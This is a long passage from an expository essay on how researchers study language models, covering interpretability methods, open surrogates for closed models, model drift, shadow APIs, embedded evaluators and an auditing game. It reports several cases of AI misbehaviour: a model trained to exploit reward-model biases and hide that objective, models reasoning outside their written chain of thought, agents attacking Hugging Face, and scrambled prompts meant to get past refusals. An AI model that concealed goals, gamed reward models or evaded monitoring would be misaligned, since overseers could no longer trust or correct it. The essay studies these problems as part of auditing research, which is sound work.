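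### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model computes. The examples show that a mechanism exists in certain cases, but not how common it is.

The graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they cannot explain why a model attends to one token and not another. This makes them nearly useless for the task in the Chinchilla study. When a multiple-choice question asks what year World War II ended, the graph shows that features at the letter B promote the answer "B", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. The Chinchilla study is older and used cruder units, but it explained more of this step because it followed the attention heads.

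Later work on Haiku has partly filled the gap. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 129 two-option questions that Haiku answered correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user first stated a harmful purpose. The researchers found that features for harm and refusal reduced attention to the correct answer, and that suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. However, they had to analyse attention separately for this one behaviour.

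Error nodes limit what attribution graphs can show about unusual prompts. In one case, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Training text contains few prompts like this, so the transcoder reproduces Haiku's computation on them poorly, but people often use such prompts to try to get around a model's safeguards.

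The graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku makes up facts about someone, a researcher has to know why the "unable to answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, much like a control that a behavioural researcher would design.

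A larger transcoder captures more of the model's activity, but it tends to split that activity into narrower features, which people then have to piece together. Haiku completed twelve different prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve.

The replacement model can also use different mechanisms from the original. When the researchers changed the same activation in both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers. Their checks on individual graphs were coarse, since they usually changed whole groups of features at once. They also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Choosing the range this way makes a positive result easier to get, but it cannot easily explain why swapping in features for California should produce "Sacramento".

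### One token in a long task

Each graph explains why a model produced one token after one prompt. Anthropic said in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, its 2025 summary for general readers, that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. An AI agent that edits software or searches the web may write many thousands of tokens. At three hours per token, explaining 10,000 tokens would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 working years.

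A researcher would study only some tokens, such as those where an agent decides to delete a file. But the reason for that decision may lie in something the agent wrote or read thousands of tokens earlier, and the graph for the final choice would show only that those earlier tokens mattered.

Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Running the method on another model is therefore realistic where the weights are available. However, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, that the gap between what models can do and what researchers can explain may widen as models grow. They also consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures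 that behavioural methods handle badly.

### Hard searches and dead salmon

Theory suggests that some of the difficulty will remain however good the tools become. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied problems such as finding the smallest part of a network that gives the same output as the whole. Checking every part is infeasible in a large network, because *n* components have 2ⁿ subsets. For the 5,200 heads and MLPs in Chinchilla, 2ⁿ has more than 1,500 digits. They proved that many such problems are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, which means that no algorithm can be both fast and correct on every such network, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP. Many of the problems remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough.

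A worst-case result like this rules out a method that always works, but it is weak evidence about the networks that training produces. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is also intractable in the worst case, yet programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points. Researchers can also settle for a circuit small enough to study, without proving that no smaller one exists. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham show that some more modest questions are tractable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites their result, is about discovering circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

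Deciding whether there is any input that would make a network produce a certain output is also intractable in the worst case, so the result does not favour behavioural tests when the goal is certainty. In practice, behavioural researchers settle for a sample of inputs, just as circuit researchers settle for the highest-ranked components.

A search may produce a false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In the standard analysis, parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had run many tests without correcting for how many they ran. A thousand independent tests at the usual 5% threshold will give about 50 positive results by chance.

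The paper repeats the experiment with BERT, an older language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. A probe could still distinguish positive from negative reviews better than chance, using 300 sentences from film reviews. This is possible because "awful" and "excellent" produce different activations even in a random network, and a probe can learn to separate them. A successful probe therefore does not show that the model has learned to judge sentiment. Other studies cited in the paper found apparently meaningful features, and even circuits, in random networks.

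Researchers can address these cases by running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model and counting only the results that go beyond what the copy produces. This takes few resources, and few sciences have such a good control. According to the paper, a deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, because different pathways can each be enough to produce the same answer. More data of the same kind will not separate these explanations, so researchers need more targeted interventions. The paper adds that purely behavioural studies have their own version of this weakness.

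The Texas swap does better than a typical probe by this standard. A copy of Haiku with random weights would not answer "Austin", and the researchers predicted a specific change in the answer. The swap shows that the "Texas" features can control the answer, but a different division of the model into features might pass the same test.

### Is full understanding the right goal?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wrote that understanding of AI's inner workings was far behind its capabilities, and that developers needed something like a medical scan to find problems such as deception before releasing a model. He hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems by 2027, but feared that very powerful AI might arrive first.

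Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied the next month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that large neural networks resemble other complex systems, such as the weather, in which many small interactions produce the overall behaviour. In their view, there may be no explanation of a terabyte of weights that is both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. They also thought that years of interpretability research had produced little of practical use.

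This is a stronger form of the complexity premise than the one in *Machine Psychology*, which refers only to "current" understanding. The failures on unusual prompts support it, because a short explanation has to omit details that may matter most in odd cases. But the argument does not rule out useful partial explanations. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend "top-down" research, which looks for patterns spread across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change behaviour. That still requires access to activations, so they reject a particular kind of explanation and not the study of internals.

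Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar position from experience. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. They were disappointed with progress towards complete reverse-engineering, including their own, and said that most existing methods struggled with large models, long chains of thought and agents.

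The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features. In hindsight, they could not say how much a better score mattered. They learned more from practical tests. They had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved mostly false. A much simpler steering vector also worked at least as well for suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. They still consider sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as the rhyme planning in Haiku.

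Nanda and colleagues argue that full reverse-engineering is one uncertain approach among several, and that an additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on something else. They do not claim that it is impossible, but they want researchers to judge it by its practical results. That seems fair, though a project that produces useful results only when nearly complete would look like a failure for most of its duration.

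In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has since shifted its focus from the long-term aim of fully understanding models to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes finding the causes of real incidents and monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning.

Lindsey argues for studying internals because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better at this than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This counts against behavioural methods, since testers may learn less from a more capable model's outputs and written reasoning about why it acted as it did. It makes internal methods more necessary but does not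 show that they work, and Lindsey's reasons have to be weighed against the limits that the same team reported in 2025.

### Cheaper readouts

Several newer methods leave out the full graph and are meant to show only what a model is representing at a given moment. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from 2026, is among those that need the least computation. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one fixed matrix for each layer. Researchers use that matrix to turn an activation into a list of words that the model seems to be representing at that layer. In the Dallas example, they would hope to see "Texas" in a middle layer, before the model answers.

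The simple average gives noisy positions as much weight as informative ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved on it by clustering activations, calculating a Jacobian for each cluster and learning how much weight to give each Jacobian, which mostly meant discarding the bad ones. Their "J++" version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably and still needs only one matrix per layer.

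Natural language autoencoders produce sentences instead of single words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both copies earned more reward the more closely the rebuilt activation matched the original. The researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They also gave it to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents with other tools. The training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so a fluent sentence may be partly wrong. The researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

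These tools mainly reduce the work of analysis. Once someone has trained or calculated them, a computer can apply them to every token of a long task, and a person can read the results without learning to interpret a graph. They do much less to explain mechanisms. A readout of "Texas" shows that the concept is present, but showing that the answer depends on it requires an intervention like the California swap.

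Automated interpretation could also reduce the work of naming components. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of individual neurons, then tested how well the descriptions predicted when the neurons would fire. They found that neurons were easier to describe than most researchers had assumed. If they are right, there may be less need for a replacement model, with its error nodes and unfaithful mechanisms.

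*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) suggests that neurons had looked so confusing because researchers usually studied what makes a neuron fire rather than what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Cammarata goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition and can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

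Even if every unit were understood, the connections between them would still need to be explained. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even perfectly clear features share a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them apart. Unrelated features can therefore have large weights between them, like the false readings of −0.5 in the two-neuron example. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Someone with only the weights could not tell these connections from the ones that matter without running the model on text.

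## Closed models: open stand-ins and changing interfaces

Google DeepMind's researchers could examine Chinchilla's internals, and Anthropic's could trace circuits in Haiku, because their employers owned the models. Most other researchers have only the public interface, and *Machine Psychology* recommends behavioural tests partly because they work through that interface. Outsiders can also examine the internals of an open-weight model and assume that the closed one works in much the same way.

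In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), at Meta, tested that assumption on eleven models. Four were Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, four were Llama models, and the other three were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A surrogate is the model researchers study in place of the target, the model they want to know about.

### Same answer, same reasons?

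The main experiment used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage to answer from. For each question, the researchers calculated the log-odds of the answer:

ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.1, the log-odds are log 8, or about 2.1. A negative value means "no" is more probable.

The log-odds also say something about the model's internals. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a number *C* that depends on the logits of every token in the vocabulary, which an outsider cannot see. Because *C* is the same for "yes" and "no", it cancels:

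ℓ = (*z*·*u*₁ − *C*) − (*z*·*u*₂ − *C*) = *z*·*v*

Here *z* is the model's final activation, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the unembedding weights for "yes" and "no", and *v* is the difference between them. The log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" therefore show how far this hidden activation points towards "yes".

To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, the researchers removed one sentence at a time and measured the change:

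Δℓ = ℓ(whole prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the sentence)

If the log-odds fall from 2.1 to 0.4, the sentence has an attribution of 1.7. The prompts averaged about eight such segments, so this took about nine queries per question.

Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation (*r*²) between the two models' log-odds, and attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between their attributions:

*F*(prediction) = *r*²(ℓ of surrogate, ℓ of target)

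*F*(attribution) = *r*²(Δℓ of surrogate, Δℓ of target)

An *r*² of 0.45 means that a straight-line formula based on one model's values accounts for 45% of the variation in the other's.

| What the researchers compared | Models | Median *r*² |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answers | all pairs | 0.72 |
| Effects of removing each sentence | all pairs | 0.45 |
| Log-odds of the answers | open with closed | 0.67 |
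| Effects of removing each sentence | open with closed | 0.40 |
| Attention to each sentence | open with open | 0.90 |
| One model's attention with another's sentence effects | open with all | 0.002 |

Noise alone did not explain the disagreement about sentences. Shuffling the attributions gave an *r*² of 0.175, and the highest achievable value, estimated from repeated measurements, was at least 0.913. With single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.17.

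This suggests that two models often give the same answer for different reasons, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Most pairs of models give positive log-odds to many of the same questions and negative log-odds to many of the others, which can produce a high *r*² even if one model's confidence is a poor predictor of the other's. When Chlenski and colleagues analysed questions with "yes" and "no" answers separately, prediction fidelity fell to 0.50 for "yes" and 0.41 for "no", while attribution fidelity was 0.43 for both. Among "yes" questions that both models got right, attribution fidelity was higher than prediction fidelity, at 0.56 compared with 0.21.

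Much of the gap between 0.72 and 0.45 therefore comes from agreement on the answer itself. Even so, about half the variation in the sentence effects remains unexplained, which is too much to identify the sentence that decided a closed model's answer. The conference abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* calls agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for carrying an explanation over to a closed model. "Insufficient" seems right, but "necessary" is doubtful if it includes agreement on confidence, because the models agreed fairly well about sentence effects on questions where their confidence hardly matched.

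### Attention as a guide to causes

The open models attended to nearly the same parts of each prompt. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose answers matched the others' poorly, attended to the same tokens. But one model's attention to a sentence accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in that sentence's effect on another model.

Chlenski and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement by splitting each effect into three factors:

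Δℓ = ‖Δ*z*‖ × ‖*v*‖ × cos θ

The first factor is the size of the change that the sentence makes to the final activation, the second is fixed for each model, and θ is the angle between that change and the yes-or-no direction. Suppose a sentence makes a change of size 10 in two models and ‖*v*‖ is 1 in both. If cos θ is 0.2 in one model and −0.1 in the other, the sentence adds 2 to the first model's log-odds and subtracts 1 from the second's. Agreement between the open models was high for the size of the change (0.84) but much lower for its direction (0.20).

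They call this pattern an "access–validity inversion", because some measurements that require white-box access agree well across models but are poor guides to what causes an answer. The result is a good warning against treating similar attention patterns as proof of similar reasoning, but it is a narrow test of mechanistic analysis. The researchers did not compare circuits or sparse-autoencoder features, or patch any activations. They also judged the internal measurements by how well they predicted the effect of removing text. That effect is itself behavioural, which gave another model's behaviour a natural advantage.

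A surrogate can still be useful for particular questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters to predict which sentence in a passage had influenced GPT-4o most. On the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for random guessing and 63% for picking sentences by the words they shared with the question and answer options. On the other prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Selecting the prompts on which Qwen was most confident did not improve accuracy.

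All these experiments used tasks with a small, fixed set of answers, whereas people mostly ask models for open-ended text. They also left out Claude and the GPT-5 family, which don't provide log-probabilities, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest closed models.

The procedure could still be run using finished text alone, but each estimate of the log-odds would take thousands of queries instead of one. If a model answers "yes" 99% of the time and "no" otherwise, the standard error of the estimate after *n* answers is roughly 1/√(*n* × 0.99 × 0.01), which is about 1 after 100 answers and 0.1 after 10,000.

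### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A closed model can change while keeping its name, whereas a saved copy of an open model stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the behaviour of both had changed.

One test asked whether a number was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the first version of the study, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

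Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the original test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and concluded that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task.

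Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the March version of GPT-4 did seem able to tell primes from composites.

But the result depends on which composite numbers they chose. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that answers "prime" unless the last digit rules it out would get all the primes and about two-thirds of the composites right, or 84% overall, which was GPT-4's score in March. The score is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 did anything better than follow this rule, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 followed it.

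The written answers do not settle the question either. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's step-by-step answers and found that the logic was mostly sound and that seven reached the right conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that GPT-4 would list the primes it had to divide by and then give a result without doing the divisions.

It is much clearer that GPT-4 had stopped writing out its steps. Although the prompt included an instruction to think step by step, the average answer fell from 638 characters in March to 3.9 in June, because the model usually gave only the verdict. Asking for the steps raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June.

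A programming test had a similar problem. It required GPT-4 to return code that would run exactly as written, but the June version often added text around the code. In the first version of the study, the researchers counted this as failure. After they removed the extra text, the June version scored higher than the March one. Both scores are valid for some purpose, since software that runs the output directly would have broken in June, while a programmer who copied the code by hand would have been better off.

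Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which a model gets mostly from its long initial training, from behaviour, which developers often change by fine-tuning. On this view, the study showed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, not that the model had lost any abilities. A behavioural researcher can tell the two apart only by varying the prompts and the scoring, so both versions of the model must still be available. OpenAI kept such versions available for only a few months. The critics could check as much as they did because Chen and colleagues had published their prompts and the models' answers.

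### Which model is answering?

Users can tell that a model's version has changed if the provider dates its models. But a company that serves somebody else's model may alter it without telling anyone. It can quantize the model, storing the weights with fewer digits to save money, or add a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to detect such changes from text alone. The researcher collects answers to the same prompts from the interface and from a trusted reference copy, then measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. In its simplest form, similarity is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token or character. The distance between the two sources is

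*D* = (similarity within reference) + (similarity within interface) − 2 × (similarity between them)

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two interface answers at 14, and a reference answer and an interface answer at 9. Then *D* = 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both sources were the same model with the same settings, all three averages would be about equal and *D* would be near zero. To see whether 8 could be due to chance, the researcher can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often *D* is at least 8.

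With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantized or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4% across the alterations tried, with a 5% false-positive rate. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per test. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 was.

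The outsider's behavioural test does very well here, since it is cheap and needs no cooperation from the provider. But the Llama tests used Meta's published weights as a reference, and nobody outside OpenAI has a reference copy of a closed GPT model. An outsider can detect a change by comparing today's answers with last month's, but cannot tell whether either set came from the advertised model. A difference in wording also may not matter for a given task. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance from the reference and the difference in programming scores.

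The problem is worse with resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 to people who live where official access is unavailable or who cannot afford it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed.

They then examined three popular services in detail. On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own interface and about 37% through each of the three services. In 11 of 24 cases, the answers failed a fingerprint test, which uses specially written prompts to identify a model by its style of response. In safety tests, some services made a model look less harmful than the official version, while others nearly doubled its harmfulness score.

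Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match with another model supports the idea of substitution but does not establish it, and that worse scores alone could come from an unstable service. The results also cover only three of the 17 services. Even without proof of substitution, uncertainty about the source damages the published papers. If a paper reports that GPT-5 refused half of a set of dangerous requests, readers need to know that the answers came from GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues want researchers to name the service they used and, where possible, verify it. An earlier audit by Cai and colleagues considered a hardware solution, in which a secure part of the chip certifies which model is running, but that requires the provider's cooperation.

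### What a second team cannot repeat

Researchers who use the official interface avoid the problems of going through a reseller, but they still face other obstacles to repeating an experiment. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) groups these into problems with versions, hidden components and missing information.

OpenAI has retired both versions of GPT-3.5 that Chen and colleagues compared, as well as the original GPT-3 models that Binz and Schulz tested. Other researchers can re-score the saved answers, but they cannot try a new control, such as Ullman's transparent bag, on those models. Failing to find the original effect in a newer model does not show that the first study was wrong.

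Providers may place a hidden system prompt before the user's message, for instance to set the model's tone or tell it what to refuse. Since models are sensitive to wording, two models may seem to differ in caution when only their system prompts differ. Michaelov and colleagues note that Anthropic is one of the few providers to publish any part of its system prompts. A chat product may also include filters, a web search or a calculator. A second team can retest the whole product, but cannot tell whether the model or one of these additions produced the result.

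An interface may also hide a model's written reasoning or show only a summary of it. In 2023, GPT-4's steps were part of its answer, so in the prime-number dispute Chen and colleagues could see that it had stopped writing them. If the interface had hidden the reasoning, they would have seen accuracy drop without knowing why. With only a summary, a researcher cannot check whether it leaves out the step that went wrong.

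How much this matters depends on what a study claims. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for existence proofs, such as showing that some language model can solve a certain problem, and for proposing solutions that people can check independently. For measuring or comparing performance, they accept closed models only "in principle", if providers guarantee fixed versions and, for comparisons, also let researchers separate the model from the rest of the product. They rule out closed models for mechanistic work. Much of the behavioural research in this field measures or compares performance, so these conditions seriously weaken the case that outsiders can study closed models well.

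Open weights solve most of these problems, since researchers can run a saved copy without the extra components. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code study used both GPT-4o and an open-weight Qwen model, so other researchers can repeat the experiment on Qwen even if GPT-4o disappears.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers choose how much outsiders can see. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that testing the final version shortly before release is not enough. Its main example was an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development, when nobody outside the company was testing. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring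 and procedures, which no test of a finished model can reveal.

The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, as Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but can require redactions in set categories, including customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

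OpenAI's November programme gives its four assessors narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. It looks at training, evaluations and use inside the company, and at whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice.
- Transluce, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, has six weeks on site to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.
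- METR and Goodfire are the other two.

The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least know some of what it could not examine.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice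 of assessors but agreed that it fell short of what the chief executive had promised.

These arrangements weaken the premise that outsiders can study closed models only by their behaviour. That has been true because developers withheld everything else, but developers can make exceptions. Most researchers still have only the public interface. The few with inside access may be able to avoid several of the problems above, for example by working with a known version of a model or reading its raw reasoning. They can also study things that are neither behaviour nor mechanism, such as how a company monitors its agents.

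A new difficulty is that outsiders may be unable to check the work. METR's first report under the Anthropic arrangement, published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes more than eleven weeks on site, about fifteen staff interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

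Embedded work does not always have this problem. In its study of four companies that spring, METR reported that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. In the Anthropic case, a British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report but did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

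## The hidden-objective audit

Arguments over how much access evaluators should have usually assume that more access helps them find more. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, at Anthropic and the research programme MATS, tested this assumption in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it, then asked four teams that did not know the goal to find it. As in Jonas and Kording's study of the microprocessor, the experimenters already knew the answer.

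### How the researchers planted the goal

The goal involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judges. If a reward model has a quirk, a language model can earn a higher score by catering to it, even when users would prefer something else. Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku this aim in three steps, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* (2025) and VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*:

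1. They trained it on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They trained it on conversations in which the assistant catered to 47 of these biases.
3. They trained it to hide the objective when someone asked about it directly.

The model also exploited the other five biases, although no training conversation had shown an assistant doing so. This suggests it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

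Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the documents described a University of Oxford study that does not exist. Some of the biases would do harm in practice, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. One supposed bias also made secrecy part of the goal. As *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes it, reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training may affect a model's behaviour.

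### Four teams and what they could see

| Teams | Access | Route to the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Weights, training data and sparse autoencoders | Features related to reward-model bias |
| One | Weights, training data and unrestricted sampling, but no sparse autoencoders | Replies that the team had begun for the model |
| One | The ordinary interface only | Did not find it |

Marks told VentureBeat that such audits take a team a few days.

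The team without sparse autoencoders won by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The team opened the reply with a fake private note from the model to itself about what not to mention, and the model filled in the rest. Prefilling is a behavioural test, but it needs an interface that lets the tester write part of the reply.

So the result compares mechanistic analysis with behavioural testing less cleanly than the three-to-one score suggests. Every team that had the weights also had the training data, which included documents that spelled out the biases. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the ordinary interface.

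Even the sparse autoencoders depended on the data, because the researchers had trained them on text that included the invented documents. In later experiments, AI agents could solve the audit with such an autoencoder but failed with one trained on text without the documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that an autoencoder may be a complicated way of searching for incriminating training data.

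After the game, Marks and colleagues compared eight techniques, this time knowing the hidden objective. Data analysis and autoencoder features did best, but two behavioural techniques also showed promise. In one, the model writes the user's next message, a role in which nobody had trained it to hide its objective. In the other, it continues a text that discusses the assistant in the third person. According to the replication, the original techniques produced a mention of reward-model bias in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples respectively. If samples are independent, an auditor would need about 250 from the first technique, or 25 from the second, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention. Collecting that many takes little effort, but the auditor would still have to recognise the clue.

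### Necessary, sufficient or faster

The prefilling team's win is good evidence that exposing this model didn't require reading its activations, but that may not hold for a better-defended model. When the replication planted the same goal in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained it harder against confessing, both techniques almost stopped working in 100 samples each. This means little for the user's-message technique, because a true rate of 1.2% would produce one mention or none about two-thirds of the time. The drop is more informative for the other technique, because a rate of 11.4% would almost never produce so few.

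The replication also found an autoencoder feature that was active both where the Llama model catered to a bias and on the invented documents. Before the training, the feature had responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. Nobody has run a blind game to test whether an auditor would understand what the feature meant.

AI agents have made it easier to study the separate question of whether internals are sufficient because, unlike people who already know the answer, they can repeat an audit from scratch. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat, data and interpretability tools solved the Haiku audit 13% of the time, and 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to solving it.

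Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested agents without the training data. They gave the agents a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, and trained it only on general text. These agents could identify the cause of the model's behaviour, while ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and then read in the activation descriptions that this was a known reward-model bias. The agent therefore had to elicit the behaviour with a test before it could find the cause in the activations.

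Two details make this result less general. The tool starts out as a copy of the audited model, so it may draw on knowledge of the documents already in its weights. When the researchers trained it on a later layer, it named individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. The result also depends on the scoring. To win, a report had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented reward-model biases, and the researchers had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals. The tool helped the agents explain the model's odd habits, which is where one would expect access to activations to be most useful, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

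The claim that access to a model's internals saves time has the least support. The two teams with sparse autoencoders found the relevant features quickly, but with so few teams, a difference in speed could easily come from skill or luck. A proper test would give many equally skilled investigators the same data and hours, and vary only their access to activations.

### AuditBench

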